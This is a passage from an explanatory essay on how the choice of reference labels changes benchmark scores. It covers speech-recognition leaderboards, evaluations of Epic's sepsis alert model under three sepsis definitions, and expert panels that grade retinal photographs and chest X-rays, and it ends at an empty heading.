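Faria and colleagues also computed precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct. All four human services scored between 97.2% and 97.5%, so they differed mainly in how much they left out. The commercial machines scored lower, at 92.9% to 96.9%, and the IBM research system scored 98.1%. Precision is useful for comparing transcripts in different styles because it ignores omissions, but for the same reason it isn't enough on its own. A system that wrote only "the bank" for the earlier sentence about going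 to the bank would have a precision of 100%.

The researchers describe the IBM system's 2.3% error rate as superhuman, and the system did beat every human service they bought, by both measures. But it was helped by tuning on the test set, which its developers had acknowledged, and by receiving the recordings already cut into utterances. The 2.3% also can't be compared with the 5.1% that IBM's best transcriber scored in 2017, because the 5.1% was measured against the uncorrected references.

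### How Artificial Analysis chose a convention

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely reported index of word error rates. The first version, from September 2025, used three public datasets: AMI (meetings), VoxPopuli (European Parliament speeches) and Earnings-22 (earnings calls). According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), the company corrected the VoxPopuli and Earnings-22 reference transcripts in February 2026 to match what speakers said. It dropped AMI because fixing its many errors would have required "a large number of judgment calls". A new private dataset of people reading prompts for voice assistants now makes up half of the index.

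One parliamentary reference began "Mr President" where the speaker had said "Thank you Mr President". A system that transcribed the two extra words would have had a WER of 12.5% on that 16-word sentence. In another reference, someone had typed "third counties" for "third countries", a plain mistake, and "the AFET opinion" for "the opinion of AFET", which looks more like editing. The company corrected both in the same pass, so its results don't separate mistakes from style.

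The company's new references, which it calls verbatim, follow its own house style. Its reviewers kept repeated words such as "the the", and grammatical errors if the words were clear. They removed fragments such as "evac-" before "evacuate" because they considered them inherently ambiguous. They left fillers as they were, since normalisation deletes them before scoring. A system would therefore lose points for typing "evac-", as Rev's verbatim rules require, or for omitting the second "the", as Rev's non-verbatim rules require.

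The corrections lowered WER by an average of 3.5 points for the parliamentary speeches and 5.6 points for the earnings calls. On the speeches, Rev's service improved by 5.4 points and Whisper large-v3 by 5.1, while Google's Chirp 2 got worse by 1.4, perhaps because it writes in a tidier style, closer to the original references. Rev's service therefore gained 6.8 points on Chirp 2 without any change to either product. That gain is larger than the spread of the whole ranking in the new index, which ran from 2.3% to 6.1%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

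The company was honest to drop AMI, because keeping it would have meant inventing a convention and presenting it as a correction. But scripted prompts then replaced the kind of speech on which conventions differ most.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* lists two further revisions to the normalisation rules, in April and May 2026, which accept more ways of writing numbers, identifiers and compound words. If a system accepts instructions, the company also tells it to "transcribe the audio verbatim", but has to score other systems on whatever style their developers gave them.

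In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked a preview model from Alibaba first at 1.7% and ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 second at 1.9%. About nine in ten entries scored between 2% and 6%. Several older products had improved slightly since February, such as Mistral's Voxtral Small, from 3.0% to 2.8%, and Rev's service, from 6.1% to 5.9%. The looser rules probably explain some of this improvement, and both of these 0.2-point changes are as large as the gap between first and second place. Hosting made a much larger difference for Whisper large-v3, which scored 4.1% on one company's servers and 10.1% on another's.

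### How the Open ASR Leaderboard differs

The Open ASR Leaderboard largely keeps the original reference transcripts of its public datasets. Srivastav and colleagues list each dataset's transcription style. Of the eight test sets in the main English ranking, four keep disfluencies (AMI, Earnings-22, GigaSpeech and TED-LIUM) and four do not (two from LibriSpeech, plus SPGISpeech and VoxPopuli). The organisers rank systems by their average across all eight.

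Earnings-22 and SPGISpeech both consist of financial calls, but only Earnings-22 keeps disfluencies in its transcripts. A repeated word therefore leads to an error on Earnings-22 if a system omits it and on SPGISpeech if the system includes it. Normalisation does not remove the repetition, so a system could do well on both only by recognising which dataset a recording came from.

Some systems may be doing something like this. In August 2026, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird's *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* tested whether 11 open models repeated known errors in the references, filled in numbers that the researchers had silenced in the audio, and switched between spellings that sound identical to suit the dataset. Several models reproduced the reference text even where it conflicted with the recording. Such a model would score better on the original references than one that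 transcribed the audio correctly.

The organisers have added private test sets that developers can't train on. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes the first 11, supplied by Appen and DataoceanAI. These also mix conventions. Seven, including DataoceanAI's scripted sets, keep disfluencies, but Appen's scripted sets do not. The default average excludes the private sets, but users can include them to see how the ranking changes.

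The two leaderboards rank some of the same systems differently. In March 2026, NVIDIA's Canary Qwen was fourth on the Open ASR Leaderboard with 5.63%, and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was seventh with 5.83%. On Artificial Analysis' index in November, Scribe v2 scored 2.2% and Canary Qwen 4.3%. Because the recordings differ as well as the references, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the reversal comes from conventions.

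### What a score between 2% and 6% can mean

Two acceptable transcripts of the same recording often differ by at least as much as these scores. The two verbatim transcripts ordered from Rev, for example, differed by about 10%. Normalisation removes only part of the difference.

A property of edit counts shows what follows. Let D(a, b) be the smallest number of word edits that turn text a into text b. For a system's output h and two references R₁ and R₂,

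|D(h, R₁) − D(h, R₂)| ≤ D(R₁, R₂) ≤ D(h, R₁) + D(h, R₂)

Suppose two acceptable references of 1,000 words each differ by 40 edits, or 4%. By the left-hand inequality, a system that scores 4% against the first could score anything from 0% to 8% against the second, and a rival that scores 2% against the first could score from 2% to 6% against the second. So the rival, which leads by two points on the first reference, could trail by up to six on the second. By the right-hand inequality, no system can score below 2% on both.

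Real systems usually fall well inside these limits. The problem is also smaller on clear, scripted speech. In February, Scribe v2 scored 1.6% on prompts read aloud and 4.1% on earnings calls, so more of the uncertainty lies in the calls. Large differences are still meaningful, and an old Google model that scores 31.2% on the current index is plainly worse than the leaders. But a one-point difference between two systems on spontaneous speech may only reflect which system's style is closer to the reference.

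Systems with equal scores can also differ in ways that users would notice. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports results on 300 clips of workplace speech containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers, file paths and commands. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER of about 10%, but Whisper got 87.3% of the values right and Parakeet 78.8%. The scoring accepts any spelling from which a reader could recover the value, so style is unlikely to explain the difference of roughly 126 values.

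### What a fair comparison with humans would hold fixed

A fair test would give the humans and the machine the same instructions that the reference follows. IBM came closer to this than Microsoft because IBM's transcribers studied the relevant guidelines first. Artificial Analysis does something similar for machines by asking for verbatim output.

Human transcribers and the system should also be given the same audio. Microsoft ensured this by giving its transcribers the same short clips as its system. When Faria and colleagues gave Google's service the boundaries of each utterance, its error rate fell from 6.42% to 5.09%, a larger change than the difference between the human scores that Microsoft and IBM reported for Switchboard.

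Testers need to decide in advance which human standard to use. One professional working alone, one whose work a colleague has checked, and the best of three are all reasonable choices, but IBM's human error rates for them on Switchboard range from 6.1% to 5.1%. Choosing the best transcriber after seeing the scores makes the standard slightly too hard, because that person may have been partly lucky.

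Even then, a single reference transcript means that human competitors are scored against one other person's choices. A better design would collect transcripts from several professionals who follow the same guide. Testers could score each person against the others, score the machine against the same transcripts and compare the averages. Any disagreement that the guide leaves open would then count against both the people and the machine. But at IBM's pace, three people would need a total of 133 to 155 hours to transcribe the 3.7 hours of NIST recordings, before anyone checked their work.

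Comparing humans and machines at equal effort suits a scientific claim about ability, but a customer may prefer to compare them at equal price. In the 2022 comparison, the human services cost between $0.79 and $2.75 per minute of audio, and the commercial machines that processed whole calls cost between $0.03 and $0.08. The cheapest human transcript, the first draft with a WER of 12.95%, had more errors than any of those machines' transcripts, though its precision was higher.

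## Sepsis alerts: one model, three official definitions

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can't check for it as directly as someone can check a transcript by replaying the recording. The guidelines of the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) put the toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths a year. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that continuously scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Testing these alerts requires a list of the patients who had sepsis, and American hospitals have three official ways to compile one.

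### Why no single test establishes sepsis

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) sets out the current international definition on behalf of a task force of 19 specialists. It describes sepsis as a syndrome, a pattern of signs whose biology is still uncertain, and says no gold standard test for it exists. Laboratories can try to grow microbes from a patient's blood or other fluids, but doctors usually have to start treatment before the results arrive, and these cultures are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases. Organ damage is easier to measure, but its cause may be unclear. *Using objective clinical data to track progress on preventing and treating sepsis* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues) lists dehydration, medication, cancer and inflammatory disease among the other possible causes.

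Each definition therefore relies on stand-ins for infection and organ damage that a hospital's records contain:

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model development | Reporting the quality of hospital care | Counting cases for public health |
| Sign of infection | A culture and antibiotics, close together | A note that staff suspect infection | A blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics |
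| Sign of inflammation | None required | At least two of four SIRS signs | None required |
| Sign of organ damage | A rise of two or more points in the SOFA score | New organ dysfunction | A ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure, high lactate, or a marked change in one of three blood tests |

The SOFA score grades six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4. The SIRS signs are an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. The original 1991 definition was based on these signs, but Singer and colleagues' task force unanimously rejected them as a way to identify sepsis. Many hospital patients who never develop an infection have at least two of the signs. Among intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand with an infection and new organ failure, one in eight had fewer than two.

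Suppose a woman with pneumonia has a normal temperature, pulse and white cell count, but needs oxygen through a mask. Her doctors take a blood culture and give her antibiotics for a week. If her oxygen measurements are poor enough for two SOFA points, she has sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under the other two definitions. SEP-1 requires at least two SIRS signs, and she has at most one. Adult Sepsis Event counts lung failure only when a patient needs a ventilator. A man with a fever, a fast pulse and failing kidneys could meet Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 but not Adult Sepsis Event, if his doctors stopped the antibiotics after two days because they no longer suspected an infection.

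The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency behind SEP-1, wants to know whether hospitals treat sepsis promptly, so its definition needs a start time. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* explains that this is when the last of the three criteria is met, provided all three are met within six hours of each other. Staff then have three hours for the first set of tests and treatments. Adult Sepsis Event comes from the CDC, the US public health agency, which wants counts that it can compare between hospitals and years. Nobody can apply the four-day antibiotic rule on the first day, but that hardly matters for a count made months later. CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* states that clinical care, research, surveillance and quality audits need different definitions.

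### The same alerts against three references

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the Early Detection of Sepsis Model, sold by the health records company Epic. They call the product perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Epic says that by May 2025, 125 organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. The model combines vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medication and other records into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes.

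The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in the northeastern United States, with Sepsis-3 as the target. They then ran it from March to August 2024 on 198,494 encounters in nine hospitals. Staff never saw the scores, so they could not affect treatment. The researchers compared the scores with all three definitions, using a version of SEP-1 that software can compute from the records.

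| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| That area divided by prevalence | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 5.8 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours |

The model does best on SEP-1 when measured by AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks patients, and best on Sepsis-3 when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true only for AUPRC.

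### What prevalence does to precision

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A strict threshold usually gives few alarms and high precision, while a loose one catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that guesses at random scores about the same as the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, because a random alarm is right that often.

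With prevalence p, the precision at any one threshold is

precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 29 have sepsis, it will give about 23 true alarms and 194 false ones, a precision of 11%. If only 12 have sepsis, it will give about 10 true alarms and 198 false ones, and precision falls to 5%, even though the alarm distinguishes patients with and without sepsis equally well in both cases.

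This change doesn't affect AUROC. In the earlier example of five patients with risk scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first and third were ill, the AUROC was 0.83. The average precision is also 0.83, because the first alarm is right, as are two of the first three. If we replace each healthy patient with ten who have the same score, the AUROC is still 0.83, since ill patients outscore healthy ones in the same share of pairs. But ten false alarms now come before the second ill patient, so only two of the first 12 alarms are right, and the average precision drops to 0.58.

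The same effect explains the disagreement at Mass General Brigham. Sepsis-3 labels about two and a half times as many encounters as sepsis as SEP-1 does, so an alarm is more likely to be right. Dividing each AUPRC by the prevalence under that definition shows how much the model improves on guessing, and ranks the definitions in the same order as AUROC, with SEP-1 first. The ratio is only a rough guide, because its maximum also depends on prevalence.

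A hospital still needs to know the model's precision because its staff have to respond to the alarms. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21.2% of encounters, or about 42,000. It caught 82.4% of the cases, but only 11.4% of its alarms were right. SEP-1 recognises at most 2,366 cases, so if the hospitals checked the same 42,000 alarms against it, no more than 5.6% could be right, and thousands of alarms that were right under Sepsis-3 would count as false.

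Prevalence can't explain why the AUROC itself ranges from 0.85 to 0.94. Part of the reason may be that the definitions place onset at different times. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score before onset, and for everyone else the highest score before discharge. Under Adult Sepsis Event, the median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours, enough for about seven scores. Under SEP-1, it was 5.8 hours, which left more time for a high score. SEP-1 onset also requires abnormal vital signs and failing organs, which show up directly in the model's inputs. This explanation fits the order of the three results, but nobody has tested it.

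The choice of patients also affects the scores. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and most of these patients were easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for Adult Sepsis Event. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was therefore 0.15 in this group, where an alert would be most useful, compared with 0.09 overall.

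### Three readings of when Sepsis-3 begins

Researchers who all use Sepsis-3 can still produce different reference labels, because it does not specify when sepsis starts. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found three readings in the literature. Onset can be when the SOFA score has risen by two points, when doctors first suspect infection, or whichever comes first. They took the time of suspicion from the records as the time of the first blood culture or antibiotics, whichever was earlier, provided that the antibiotics followed the culture within 72 hours or the culture followed the antibiotics within 24 hours.

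They tested the readings on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. For each reading, they trained three types of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead: a set of decision trees, of the type that had won a 2019 competition on sepsis prediction; a neural network for data that arrive over time; and a Cox model, a statistical method for estimating the time until an event. The table gives the AUROC of each.

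| Model | Onset at organ damage | Onset at suspicion | Onset at the earlier of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Cox model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The choice of model changes the AUROC by up to 5 points within a column, and the choice of onset changes it by up to 6 within a row. The decision trees score highest and the Cox model lowest in every column, so the reference changes the scores here but not the ranking. For podcasts, the choice between verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts does change the ranking.

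Comparing results from different publications can mislead. Suppose one team reports 0.829 for the decision trees, with onset at the earlier event, and another reports 0.844 for the Cox model, with onset at suspicion. Both say they used Sepsis-3. A reader would conclude that the Cox model is better, although it scores at least 2.5 points lower whenever both models are evaluated against the same reference.

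Much of the effect comes from an exclusion rule. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, since a model would have had little time to predict it. For example, a patient's organs might begin to fail in the second hour, and doctors might order a culture in the twelfth. If onset is the moment of suspicion, the patient stays in the study, and the model can use ten hours of data recorded after the organs began to fail. Under either of the other readings, onset is in the second hour and the patient is excluded. The "earlier of the two" reading removes the most patients, including many whose sepsis would have been easy to predict.

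When the researchers applied the same exclusions to all three readings and retrained the models, the spread between readings shrank from 4.0 points to 2.2 for the decision trees, from 6.3 to 1.2 for the neural network and from 6.4 to 1.5 for the Cox model. So for the neural network and the Cox model, about four-fifths of the apparent effect of onset time came from which patients remained in the study. The remaining differences are small for test sets of at most 317 admissions.

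Other choices had less predictable effects. Sepsis-3 accepts cultures of any body fluid, and when Cohen and colleagues counted cultures of other fluids as well as blood, every model did worse under every reading. Widening or narrowing the period in which the SOFA score had to rise made little difference to performance, though it changed the number of patients considerably.

### Labels made from doctors' orders

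In all of these tests, the reference labels depend partly on decisions by the clinicians the alert is supposed to help. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it, a patient has sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody suspected an infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, even if they died of it. The benchmark would record an alert for that patient as a false alarm, although hospitals want the software to catch such cases.

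The lead time has the same weakness. Dutta and colleagues report a median warning of 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3, measured from the alarm to the culture or antibiotics. If the model raises an alarm at 10:00 and the doctor orders a culture at 11:00, the lead time is one hour. At a slower hospital, where the doctor orders the culture at 14:00, the same alarm for the same patient has a lead time of four hours. The reported median therefore measures how far the model was ahead of the doctors at these nine hospitals.

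Showing alerts to staff might even cause some false alerts to be scored as correct. Suppose a patient's SOFA score has risen for a reason other than infection, and an alert prompts the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. The patient now meets Sepsis-3, so the alert counts as a success. Dutta and colleagues ruled this out by running the model silently. In a hospital that already uses the alerts, Adult Sepsis Event would be a safer reference, because doctors often stop antibiotics within four days if they find no infection.

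A model can also score well by picking up signs that doctors are already worried. In a 2024 study that Dutta and colleagues cite, Kamran and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model using only the scores it produced before treatment began. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Dutta and colleagues ran a similar check on the second version, using only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. They found a small decline for SEP-1 and none for Sepsis-3 or Adult Sepsis Event.

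The researchers conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse in the period before doctors had recognised sepsis. But doctors often order a lactate test when they are worried about sepsis. Using only the scores from before that order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75 and raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38. The most likely reason is that this check left a sicker group of patients, in which sepsis was more common and harder to tell apart from other illnesses. If so, the model's advantage over a doctor who is already worried about sepsis is smaller than its headline score suggests.

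Treatment decisions also affect who counts. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* points out that Adult Sepsis Event identifies lung or circulatory failure from the treatment a patient receives. A frail patient whom doctors decide not to put on a ventilator is therefore less likely to count than a stronger patient whose lungs are in the same condition. Some studies are also circular. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a 2026 review, found severity scores such as SOFA used as labels in some studies and as model inputs in others. A model whose inputs include the components of its own label can score well by reproducing the label's definition.

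### Whether one standard definition would help

Cohen and colleagues want doctors and machine learning researchers to agree on one gold standard that software can extract from hospital records. The need to compare studies is a strong argument for this. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 22 studies. Twelve used the older Sepsis-2 criteria or related ones, nine used Sepsis-3, and one used the judgment of intensive care staff. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6% across studies, partly because some teams had removed healthy patients to balance their data. The reviewers could not combine the results. Published tests of Epic's first model are also hard to compare. They include an AUROC of 0.63 against a definition based on SEP-1, 0.77 against Sepsis-3 and 0.83 against billing codes, but all were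 at different hospitals, so nobody can tell how much of the range is due to the definition.

A standard would have to be shared code, because studies can use the same name for different criteria. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's second model on 31,951 hospitalisations at another Boston network and also called their reference Sepsis-3. But they looked for a rise in qSOFA, a quick bedside check of breathing, blood pressure and alertness, whereas Dutta and colleagues used the full criteria. Singer and colleagues had offered qSOFA as a prompt for further investigation and wrote that it did not define sepsis by itself. *FedSepsis*, which describes a detection system for small devices, defines onset in a fourth way, as the latest period in which a patient meets both criteria.

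Even with a common definition of sepsis, the score would still depend on how it is calculated. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 when they judged each hospitalisation by its highest score, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. This drop of 0.24, with the same patients and the same definition, is far larger than the 0.09 between the best and worst definitions across all of Dutta and colleagues' encounters, or the 0.06 that Cohen and colleagues found between readings of the onset. Part of the drop may come from averaging, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, which gave the model no credit for the fact that 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues, who had trained the model on their own hospitals'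 data, still got 0.84 for individual predictions.

The deeper objection to a single standard is that it would make the scores comparable without making them right for every user. The task force had no true cases to check its criteria against, so it tested how well they predicted death and long stays in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues note that Sepsis-3 is therefore better at finding infected patients who are likely to do badly than at establishing who has sepsis. If every developer trained on Sepsis-3, a public health agency that needs stable counts could not tell from the rankings which model suited it. Developers would also have a reason to favour whichever onset time is easiest to predict. Cohen and colleagues warn against choosing an onset time on that basis. Their models did best when onset was set at the time infection was suspected, but they consider the moment of organ damage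 the most clinically meaningful.

Asking experts to label each case wouldn't remove the choice either, because physicians often disagree about who has sepsis (Giacobbe, Signori and colleagues, 2021, *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques*).

It seems better to standardise the code for each definition and report a model's results under all of them, with the prevalence beside each score. Sepsis researchers can do this with far less work than speech researchers, because a second list of sepsis cases takes only another query on the same records and some checking. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patients' records by hand to confirm that their queries worked.

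The definition can distort a hospital's evidence that its alerts save lives. Rhee and colleagues describe a health system that reported that sepsis mortality fell by more than half after an improvement campaign, but it had counted twice as many cases. If 20 of 100 patients die, and greater awareness adds 100 milder cases who all survive, the death rate halves even though just as many patients die. Dutta and colleagues raise the same doubt about the only study to report a possible benefit from Epic's model. That study reported that the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts, but it identified patients by billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis tend to find and record more of it. A trial could avoid the problem by randomly assigning wards to use the alerts or not, and counting deaths among all their patients, whether or not they were labelled septic.

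## Medical images: expert panels and independent tests

When doctors dispute a sepsis label, they can only review the patient's records and argue about criteria. Disputes over medical images seem easier to settle, because every expert can look at the same picture and sometimes a better test can show who was right. Some researchers have a panel of experts agree on a reference. Others check the image against independent evidence, such as another kind of scan or a tissue sample.

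### Grades for the diabetic retina

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer patients whose damage has passed a certain point. *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms* (Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common scale in public datasets is an international one with five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. An eye is graded mild if it has only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots. A small bleed makes it moderate. Since a small bleed can also look like a red dot, the grade may depend on whether a grader takes a single spot for a microaneurysm or a bleed. One older scheme distinguishes them partly by size, with the line at 125 microns,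 an eighth of a millimetre.

Grading schemes also differ on when to refer a patient for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of vision. A flat photograph shows swelling poorly, so graders look for hard exudates, yellowish deposits left by leaking vessels. They measure how far these are from the centre in widths of the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Nakayama and colleagues report that Britain's NHS scheme refers patients with deposits within half a disc diameter of the centre, while the international and Scottish schemes refer them within one; this quadruples the area in which a deposit counts. An AI system that flags a patient for referral because of a deposit at three-quarters of a disc diameter would be right under the Scottish rule but wrong under the NHS one.

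### What discussion adds to a vote

Google researchers measured how much the reference depends on how experts settle their disagreements. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs alone, then discussed every image with any disagreement until all three agreed. The researchers could then compare each specialist's own grades, the majority vote, and the adjudicated grades from the discussion.

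By the adjudicated grades, 210 photographs were moderate or worse. Working alone, the specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of these, and their majority vote had caught 88%. All of them were about 99% specific. These figures probably overstate the specialists' accuracy a little, because each specialist helped decide the final grade. Three general ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions caught 75% to 76% alone and 84% by majority vote.

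The majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases, including 22 that it had graded as having no retinopathy. Over the whole set, discussion raised 97 grades above the majority's and lowered 16. This pattern could arise if a specialist pointed out a dot that the other two had overlooked, or if the group tended to give way to its most cautious member. The grades alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

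A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel, and gave a likely reason for each difference. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 and image artefacts, such as dust on the lens, for 39. These were mistakes or misleading photographs. Another 30 were disagreements about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a bleed, and 26 were about how extensive the damage was. In those 56 cases, the graders may have seen the same spots but judged them differently.

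The published scale left some cases unclear, such as whether an eye with numerous bleeds was moderate or severe, so the panel had to set some of the rules itself. Many disagreements disappeared once the three specialists had agreed on more precise definitions. Afterwards, all three said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in everyday practice. The panel therefore partly created the standard during adjudication, and a different panel using the same published scale could have settled on different rules.

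When grading macular oedema, some of the specialists had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, although the protocol for the test photographs set the limit at one. The panel regraded these images by the protocol, and the researchers left the specialists' original oedema grades out of the analysis. But the researchers had tuned their model on photographs graded by the two-diameter rule. The model flagged 172 of the test photographs for oedema, 97 of them wrongly. Some of those 97 may have had deposits between one and two disc diameters from the centre, in which case the model was following the rule it had been tuned to. The published results don't show how many did.

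### Improvements that a majority vote can hide

Krause and colleagues also scored three versions of their model against both references. The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The table gives the AUROC for moderate or worse retinopathy.

| Version of the model | Against majority grades | Against adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
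| Sharper images, more training data and other changes | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The total improvement was 0.044 against the adjudicated grades and 0.034 against the majority grades. The gap is larger in the last row, where the final set of changes added 0.026 against adjudicated grades but only 0.008 against majority grades. A team that used majority grades might have decided that those changes weren't worth the trouble.

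The contrast was greater when the task was to detect mild or worse disease. Higher image resolution raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated grades, but by only about 0.01 against majority grades. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the original model's images and about seven in the higher-resolution ones, so the new model could detect some that the original couldn't. Many of these were missing from the majority grades. Of the 125 photographs that the panel finally graded as mild, the majority had graded 58 as healthy. When the new model detected the microaneurysm in one of those, that counted as a false alarm under the majority grades.

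The researchers had chosen the model's settings using 3,737 other images graded by adjudication. This may have made the final version better suited to that style of grading, which could also explain part of the difference.

### Whether a second panel would agree

An adjudicated grade is a good reference only if it doesn't depend too much on who sat on the panel. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Three radiologists from one group and three from another read each image independently. Each trio then discussed its disagreements in up to two rounds of anonymous written comments, so that a senior colleague couldn't dominate. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

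The table shows how well readings from the two groups matched. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. "Any reader" means the trio's answer was yes if at least one member said yes.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | "Any reader" in each trio | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
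| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Opacity in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion resolved 88% of disagreements within the panels in two rounds or fewer. Each panel could have published its answers as an expert consensus. But the two consensuses agreed only moderately with each other, and for nodules they agreed slightly less than the votes had. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, discussion led the two panels to opposite conclusions.

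The results for fractures are encouraging. Readers disagreed because someone had overlooked a subtle break, and they generally accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. For fractures, the "any reader" rule does just as well without discussion. Fluid in the lungs is harder because the radiologists saw the same faint markings but disagreed about how much was enough to count. Discussion helped each panel settle on a threshold, but the two panels chose different ones. After discussion, one panel reported 25 to 66 more positive images than the other for every finding except fractures. For nodules, the same panel tended to answer "maybe" where the other said no, and the researchers counted "maybe" as yes.

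Duggan and colleagues recommend a different method for each finding. They would count a fracture as present if any reader reports one. For fluid or an enlarged heart, they would first agree on a written threshold and then use a panel. For nodules, they suggest another kind of scan may be necessary. These recommendations seem right, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

Makers of commercial products often use fewer graders than a panel. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 AI products for eye images approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Researchers had tested their accuracy on 167 datasets, typically against people who graded the same images. One person labelled 17% of the datasets, two people labelled 26%, and three or more labelled 25%. The studies didn't specify the number of graders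 for the rest.

Some of the studies with one grader used another expert only when the AI and the grader disagreed. This saves money but favours the AI. Suppose 100 eyes have the disease, the AI and the grader both miss five of them, and the AI alone misses ten more. The expert confirms the disease in the ten disputed eyes, but nobody rechecks the five that both missed. The reference then contains 95 diseased eyes, of which the AI found 85, so it scores 89% although it found only 85% of the diseased eyes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a test in a national screening programme, used a similar shortcut. Where specialists had not adjudicated an image, the reference was the grade that the algorithm and a regional grader had agreed on.

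### Dental X-rays against a CT scan

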